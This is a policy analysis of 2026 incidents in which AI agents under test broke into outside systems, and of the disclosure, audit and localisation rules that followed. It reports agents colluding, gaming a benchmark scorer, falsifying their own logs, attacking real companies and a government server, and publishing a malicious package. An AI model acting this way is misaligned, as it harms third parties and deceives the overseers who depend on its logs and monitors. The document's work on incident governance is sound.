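# Government responses to AI agent incidents: disclosure, audit and localisation rules and what they cost

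## The 2026 incidents and the three kinds of duty they prompted

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions through software tools, such as browsing websites, running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. During 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into computer systems belonging to other companies and to the Australian government, and sent false or unfinished forms to American public bodies. All three are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The responses from governments and the companies cover what a developer must report, who may check its systems, and where it must store and process data. Some are law, while others are bills, demands from officials or promises by the companies.

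### How an agent under test reaches outside systems

An AI agent receives a goal and a set of tools, whereas a chatbot returns text to the user. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gives coding environments and email clients as typical tools. The model writes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next action. A single run can last a day or longer.

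Before release, developers test how well a model can break into computers to decide how much protection the finished product needs. They usually use a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a tester hides a piece of secret data on a machine belonging to an invented company and tells the agent to find it. The agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that should have no route to the internet. Testers also remove the filters that stop the public version from helping with hacking, because the filters would mask what the model can do. Containing the agent then depends heavily on the sandbox. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on this one layer of protection when it needed several.

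The layer failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw. At Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for several developers, a faulty set-up gave a model internet access even though its instructions stated that it had none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions while it had live internet access, which the Institute had given it deliberately. Many other agents need the web for their work, such as looking up statistics or practising filling in forms, and an instruction may be their only boundary.

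### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the incident that followed to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

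OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had written to one another on an improvised message board. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, had studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve because of a defect in the benchmark. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and this search led to the attack, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

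The agents also worked on falsifying their own activity logs. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small faked passages. This matters for any reporting rule because the logs are the main evidence of what an agent did. METR's counts are estimates. Its team had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, OpenAI defined the period of study, and the team gave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

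Hugging Face detected and contained the intruding agent without OpenAI's help, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking anyone. Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI named its own models as the source on 21 July, a day after it described a separate case in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

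The agents had reached the live systems behind Hugging Face's service. Nobody was hurt, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report no disruption of critical infrastructure and no serious harm to property. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

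### Anthropic's models and three organisations, later four

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company began on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic notified Irregular, which had built the tests, and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The earliest intrusion was in April. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and the company was still trying to reach the third.

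The worst of the three involved Claude Opus 4.7. The invented company in the exercise shared its name with a real one. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

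In July Anthropic attributed all this mainly to a faulty set-up. But in a September reassessment, after re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at its target, which the July account had not mentioned, and added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed the files for that incident. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

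### Google's Gemini and three companies

The same weakness at Irregular had affected other developers. In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a capture-the-flag exercise in which the invented target again had a real company's name. An Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the firm had notified the relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google says it contacted the affected companies. The harm appears slight. Gemini stopped after identifying the targets as real companies and reportedly retrieved no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

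Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Fischer and Presta say the company had been silent for nearly two months and commented only because the newspaper asked it to.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The fullest record of this case is a set of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) arranges them by date. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Medicare's statistics reporting service and retrieved public and non-public material. OpenAI later told Services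 Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files on the server and created a small test file there. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July, nobody in Canberra knew that an OpenAI agent had been inside a government server five weeks earlier. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company informed Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address that takes security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, began to validate it on 14 September, and confirmed the vulnerability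 the next day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, and the public learned of it later that month.

The government then ordered a review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls OpenAI's later cooperation constructive but finds the timing and method of its first disclosure inadequate. It is nearly as critical of the government's own arrangements, which officials had designed for malicious attacks and which did not capture the wider significance of an incident with no attacker. OpenAI has apologised and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its inquiry.

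### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed two more episodes on 9 October, neither of them a break-in. In one, a model had instructions to fill in a practice copy of a United States government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

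The other episode began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, while being tested on randomly chosen webpages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic detected the event in late September and told the police on 7 October, and the police criticised the delay. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved American public bodies, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Safety engineers would class both episodes as near misses, or something close to it, because a safeguard failed but serious harm did not follow.

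The victim of the Hugging Face attack noticed it within days. The other events came to light through the developers' own records or a contractor. The delays fall into separate stages.

| Incident | From the act to the developer's knowledge | From knowledge to telling the affected party | From knowledge to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | up to 54 days | at least 29 days | about six weeks |
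| Three organisations (Anthropic) | about three months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | about ten weeks | one to two weeks | about two weeks |
| Three companies (Google) | two to three months | – | about seven weeks |

The longest wait in every row is the first one, before the developer knew about the incident. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten that wait. It could have affected the later stages of the Medicare and Gemini cases, if the law covered those events.

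### Agents under test and agents in use

These agents were all in training, in testing or in internal use by a developer. None was deployed, meaning used by customers or the public. An agent can be undeployed even when its model is already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, but the agent that wrote to the Philadelphia police was part of an internal exercise. A law whose duties begin when a product reaches the market may therefore not cover the setting in which most of the 2026 incidents happened.

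Protection is also weakest in that setting. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the company's three main incidents, though this was a test of its own product. It also found that a separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation.

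Incidents involving released models in 2026 more often began with people. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a possible "jailbreak" in Fable, a way for a user to get round the model's safeguards and extract information about software vulnerabilities. A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and received no detailed statement of the concerns, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The research firm Gartner called the order the first case of a government blocking a model that customers were already using, in a note that Axios' *The hidden risk of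 Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes an earlier case on the border between testing and release. In April, a small group in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited trial of it, and kept using it, though not for hacking. No agent exceeded its instructions in either case. The weak point was the control over who could use the model and for what. In June, the government had an obvious way to intervene because there was a service to shut off. It has no such option when an agent has already finished its run inside a developer's test range, and outsiders may never hear of that run unless the developer tells them.

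### Reporting, audit and localisation

Reporting duties address that dependence by requiring a developer to tell a public authority about an incident within a set time. Related publication duties require it to make information public, such as a description of its safety procedures or a report on a new model. The Medicare case suggests that who receives a report matters as well as the deadline, since OpenAI notified the agency but the message took nine days to reach the officials responsible for a national response.

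An audit is a check of a developer's systems, conduct or claims against a stated standard, by someone with access to the evidence. It tests whether the developer's account is true and its safeguards work. When Anthropic looked again in September, it found that its July explanation did not hold up, which is some reason to want more than a prompt first report. METR, whose work on Hugging Face was one form of audit, has set out what independent investigators should establish, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions. They include which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

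Localisation rules require data, processing, staff or a legal presence to be in a particular territory, which affects whose officials and courts can reach them. Australia's difficulty was that the evidence about a breach of its own server was held by a company in the United States. The PM&C review recommends that the government keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia to gain leverage over them, but this is not yet a rule. Storing data in Australia would not by itself have kept the agent out, because the agent came in through a public web interface.

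### Grades of legal force

Officials and companies use the word "requirement" loosely, and much of the announced response to the incidents is not legally binding. Laws in force, meaning those an authority can apply today, include California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the law's narrow definition of such an incident. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay.

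New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 have been enacted but do not yet apply. They will cut the reporting window to 72 hours from the beginning of 2027, so neither governed anything that happened in the summer of 2026. In Australia, the PM&C review only recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, and the government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until parliament passes a law, developers will have no such duty to report.

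Executive demands are harder to classify because their force depends on the legal authority behind them. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, though no federal statute clearly requires this. The June order against Anthropic also came from the executive, but it was based on export-control powers, and the company shut down two products the same night.

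A pledge is a company's own promise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Voluntary guidance has similar force. In October, for example, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published practices for handling agent incidents. No regulator can fine a developer for breaking the guidance itself, but whether the developer followed it may later count in a lawsuit or a contract.

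## Which events must be reported

Whether any reporting deadline applied to the 2026 incidents depends on how each law defines a reportable event. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws require public companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors and, in all 50 states, require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. If an agent escapes from a test but takes no such information, it may trigger neither rule, and only the newer laws written for AI might require a report.

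### California's "critical safety incident"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four events that a frontier developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
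- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

Which events must be reported depends largely on the definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that, in that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries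 out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The legislature therefore had in mind events such as an agent hacking a company on its own initiative, but a developer must report such a hack only if it causes enormous harm. Deception is the only listed event that a developer must report when nobody has been harmed, and even then the behaviour must show an increased risk of harm on that scale.

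The Hugging Face attack comes closest to meeting the deception clause. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they wrote to one another, and some falsified their activity logs. One could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for evaluations would not obviously apply, because the benchmark was designed to elicit hacking, not the forging of logs. It is harder to show that the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. California officials concluded that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That conclusion fits the wording reasonably well, but the developer makes this judgment first, in private, and a cautious one could have read the deception clause the other way and filed a report.

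California had considered requiring reports on a wider range of events. SB 1047 would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model to the Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and later signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but now wants the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

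State officials cannot widen the definition themselves. The Department of Technology must review parts of the law by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it reviews which models and developers the law covers, not which events they must report, and it can only make recommendations to the legislature. The law's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, to include weight theft that damages property, but this does not extend the company's own duty to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company does not have to tell the Office about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The company can lawfully stay silent until one of the four events happens, even though an employee who raises the danger may have legal protection.

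### New York and Illinois

New York also started with a broader definition. According to Mondaq's summary of the original RAISE Act, a reportable "safety incident" included an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. An agent that attacks a company to find out how a test is scored seems to fit that example, although a developer could have disputed the link to critical harm. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment that replaced it became law on 27 March 2026. That was a little over three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

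The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four events and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It requires less certainty than California's law. The duty to report begins once a developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company with ambiguous logs could not wait until it was sure. Small events do not have to be reported, even if the developer is certain they occurred.

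Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois' definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to the other two, and Fischer and Presta describe the definition of a critical safety incident as essentially the same. The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 on 27 May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so all three legislatures had settled on their wording before the public knew of any of the summer's break-ins.

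### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system has to lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
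- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's thresholds are far lower than California's. One death is enough, and the property test has no dollar minimum. But the list covers only results that have already happened. The EU has no counterpart to California's deception clause, so an agent that deceives its developer without causing any of these results falls outside Article 3(49).

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act also leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. Draft guidance from the European Commission helps a little. Under it, whether harm to property is serious depends on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is (Taylor Wessing, 2025). But the guidance covers the reporting duty in Article 73, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. Freshfields points out that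 it does not address Article 55, under which developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office. Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, so the draft still suggests how the Commission interprets it.

The Commission's separate guidelines for general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign to help show that they comply with the Act, does too. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists a "serious cybersecurity breach" as one of the reporting tiers for these models, with cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples. Article 3(49) has no such category. The guidelines are not binding, and a voluntary code cannot add a new kind of harm to the Act.

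### Three incidents against the definitions

The table applies each definition to the known facts of three incidents. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect, so their results are hypothetical.

| Reportable event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: weight theft causing injury | Fails: no injury | Fails: no injury | Fails: no injury |
| States: harm from a catastrophic risk | Fails: far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | Fails: far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | Fails: no comparable harm |
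| States: loss of control causing injury | Fails: no injury | Fails: no injury | Fails: no injury |
| States: deception of the developer | Probably fails: agents faked logs, but a materially higher catastrophic risk is hard to show | Fails: no reported deception of OpenAI | Fails: no reported deception of Anthropic |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | Fails: nobody hurt | Fails: nobody hurt | Fails: nobody hurt |
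| EU: disruption of critical infrastructure | Fails: none reported | Fails: no irreversible disruption reported | Fails: no disruption reported |
| EU: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Fails on the reported facts | Fails: no evidence of access to personal information | Fails: none reported |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Disputed: intruders reached live systems, but no serious damage reported | Fails: the agent created one small test file | Fails: none reported |
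| EU guidelines and Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Met, but not binding as law | Probably met, but not binding as law | Fails: no break-in |

The Medicare column is perhaps the most surprising, because an AI agent broke into a national government's server and the incident fits only a category that the Commission added through guidance. Even if it had been reported under these laws, the report would have gone to Brussels or Sacramento, not Canberra. California's statute lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's is more flexible and lets the state share reports with "other governmental entities".

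The 20 incomplete visa applications fall outside every category, and few people would call them a catastrophe. But they are clear evidence that an agent acted on a live government website when its developer had told it to practise on a copy.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack in Europe?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta go through the listed harms, find none that clearly occurred, and say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. They cite Bastians and Herbosch in support, although the two articles reach different conclusions about this incident.

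Harm to property is one possible ground for a duty to report. OpenAI had to report if a compromised service and the cost of securing it again amount to serious harm to property. The word "indirectly" supports this reading because it covers losses that follow from an attack as well as damage the agents did themselves. However, the Commission's draft for high-risk systems takes into account how permanent the damage is, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion within days.

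The simpler route is to rely on the Commission's inclusion of cybersecurity breaches, which describes the attack exactly. But a company could challenge this in court by arguing that the Act lists four kinds of harm and that the Commission had no authority to add a fifth.

OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research prototype that it did not intend to release, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. It is also unsettled how far that exclusion protects a developer whose test reaches someone else's systems. The duty would be hardest to apply to an incident involving only unreleased models.

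For now the AI Office is acting as though the duty applies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the Office's investigation of OpenAI as the first test of the rules' enforcement. By late November the Commission was also questioning Anthropic (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company deciding whether to report will probably give more weight to the risk of an investigation than to the doubts about Article 3(49). However, the text of the Act supports those doubts more than it supports the Commission's position, and a duty that rests on guidance is easier to challenge than one in the statute.

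### The case for reporting near misses

The obvious remedy is to require reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. This is the first recommendation in GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Wei and Heim (2025) had already used "incident" to cover both harm events and near misses in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, though they acknowledged that there was no consensus definition.

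The first argument for reporting incidents that hurt no one is that investigators can often still learn from them why the agent acted as it did and why the safeguards failed. When Anthropic's practice page failed to load, the model sent applications through the real visa form. The State Department's later decision not to process them has no bearing on why the model sent them.

This holds best when the near miss and the feared harm have the same mechanism. The visa forms are good evidence about agents that mistake a live website for a practice one, but poor evidence about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. A regulator that collected only the most common incidents could learn very little about the disasters the laws were written to prevent.

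Near misses are also more frequent, so there are more of them to learn from. No breakout has clearly met the definition in the state laws, even though agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into the systems of as many as nine organisations. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Unless another event qualified, the first summary will include no incidents from the year in which these intrusions began.

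If a rule requires reporting only after someone is injured, a developer's duty to report depends partly on luck. The harmful package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on whichever systems downloaded it during the hour or so it was online. If one of them had controlled equipment in a hospital, the same act could have injured someone and become a serious incident under EU law.

Legislators still have a decent reason to base reporting rules on outcomes. Outsiders can check whether someone died or a database was destroyed, but whether an event "could have" caused harm is speculative, and almost any mistake by an agent might qualify. A near-miss rule therefore needs an observable trigger, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission or falsifying records its developer relies on. Neither trigger requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe. California's deception clause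 does, which makes it hard to tell whether it covers the Hugging Face case.

### Would a regulator drown in reports?

The main practical objection to requiring a report for each agent that oversteps its instructions is the number of reports. Such a rule would have produced hundreds about the Hugging Face attack alone, and ordinary use would produce far more. If one run in 100,000 went wrong in a minor way, a billion runs would produce 10,000 reports for a state emergency office to read.

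That is a strong argument against reporting every error, but a much weaker one against a rule limited to intrusions. Anthropic found only four serious cases in searches of its own records. The true number could be higher, because the company was judging its own models and its first search missed one of the four, but even several times as many would be manageable. Counting by event would also help, since 700 agents attacking one company would then require only one report.

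Severity tiers can deal with much of the rest. A developer might have to report promptly when an agent enters or alters an outside system, but only count the failures that stayed inside the sandbox. The visa forms would fall near the boundary, since the model used a public form and did not break in. The EU's reporting scheme for general-purpose models already sorts events by type of harm, so tiers would not be new to regulators.

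Periodic summaries would probably be enough for the lower tier. California already requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers could include a count of near misses and a short account of the causes in the same document. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

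Experience in other fields suggests combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim examined nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and discuss mandatory thresholds, with voluntary channels for everything else. Dixon and Frase also drew on reporting systems outside AI to argue for a hybrid scheme in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). Voluntary reporting matters because no list of triggers will anticipate every new kind of failure.

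Even with tiers, summaries have the weakness that the developer decides what counts as minor. Anthropic's July account of its own incidents left out the deletion of records at one target, even though the company was investigating in earnest at the time. GovAI's brief recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, which would at least let officials check later how a company had classified its incidents.

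The more awkward problem is that a reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for incidents. Anthropic learned of its intrusions because it chose to search its records, and a firm that expects trouble from each discovery has a reason to search less. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they suggest infrastructure that makes reports easier to file. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Without such measures, requiring companies to report more kinds of events might lead to fewer discoveries as well as more paperwork.

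### Training, testing and internal use

GovAI's second recommendation is to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Much of this is already law in the American states. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, and the reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. So the severity threshold kept the Hugging Face attack out of California's law, not the fact that OpenAI's agents were undeployed. Adding the word "testing" to the statute without changing the threshold would not have brought the attack under the law.

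SB 53 also has two smaller gaps. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model that misbehaves early in training may not yet count. The deception clause also exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception. Some exemption is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and need not report it every time. But a developer could describe a broad test as designed to elicit almost anything. It would be safer if the exemption no longer applied once an agent's conduct reached a system outside the test.

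This recommendation would matter more in Europe, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Stating clearly that the reporting duty covers harm to outsiders during testing would remove one of the better arguments against having to report it.

### Open-weight models and smaller developers

All these duties depend on the developer being able to see what its agents do. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot, because the logs, if there are any, are on the machine of whoever is running the model. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that reporting should extend along the whole deployment supply chain, which would include businesses that build agents on other companies' models.

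They also object to using computing power to decide who must report. A small model with access to a web browser and a company's payment system may be more dangerous than a larger one that only answers questions, so they would consider the agent's autonomy, tool use and setting instead. They note that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

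California requires reports only from frontier developers, meaning companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the 10²⁶ threshold, so a small firm that adapts a downloaded model is usually not covered. The state encourages reports about less powerful models but does not require them. Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must report critical safety incidents, although the law's fines apply only to larger ones. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the statute that their models might one day need further legislation.

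The known break-ins during testing in 2026 all involved the largest companies' models, which gives some support to starting with those companies. But it is weak evidence that everyone else is safe. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts, while a small business running a downloaded agent may have no records and may not know that anything went wrong. The victim may also not know whom to tell, because it can be hard to tell who is running an intruding agent. Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI publicly named its own models as the source. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it.

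Extending the duty to thousands of small operators now would probably produce reports of very uneven quality. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for AI incidents, and they want standards for both reporting and analysing them. Large developers could adopt such standards first. Until smaller operators can follow them too, a voluntary channel like the one California has opened to the public is a reasonable way to learn about agents that no frontier developer is monitoring.

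## Reporting and publication duties already enacted

Three American states and the European Union have enacted laws on whom a developer must tell, how soon and in how much detail, once it decides that an event meets one of these definitions. The same laws require developers to publish safety documents whether or not anything has gone wrong.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
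|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations |
| Clock starts | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Act: not specified. Code: awareness of the model's involvement |
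| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

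### Coverage and starting dates

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so it was in force throughout the year's incidents. Illinois' SB 315 covered none of them because its duties don't apply until 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the day before OpenAI began the test run that led to the Hugging Face attack.

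From 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents and publish reports on new models, but large developers need not publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor until 2028. In the first year, a large developer's report on a new model must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have one. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

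The EU's threshold is lower. The reporting duty in Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can therefore have to report to the EU about a model that is too small to be covered by California's law.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A company must file a statement listing its offices in the state, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact, and it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without one. The regulator can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. The contact list is modest but useful, because a regulator's urgent question to a developer could easily go unread, as OpenAI's warning did in the Medicare case when it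 sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

### When the clock starts

In California, a developer has 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", but the statute does not define discovery. If an engineer finds suspicious logs and the company needs ten days to establish what they mean, the 15 days run, on a strict reading, from the day the engineer found the logs. The company's lawyers could argue that it did not discover a critical safety incident until the inquiry was over, which would give it 25 days from finding the logs.

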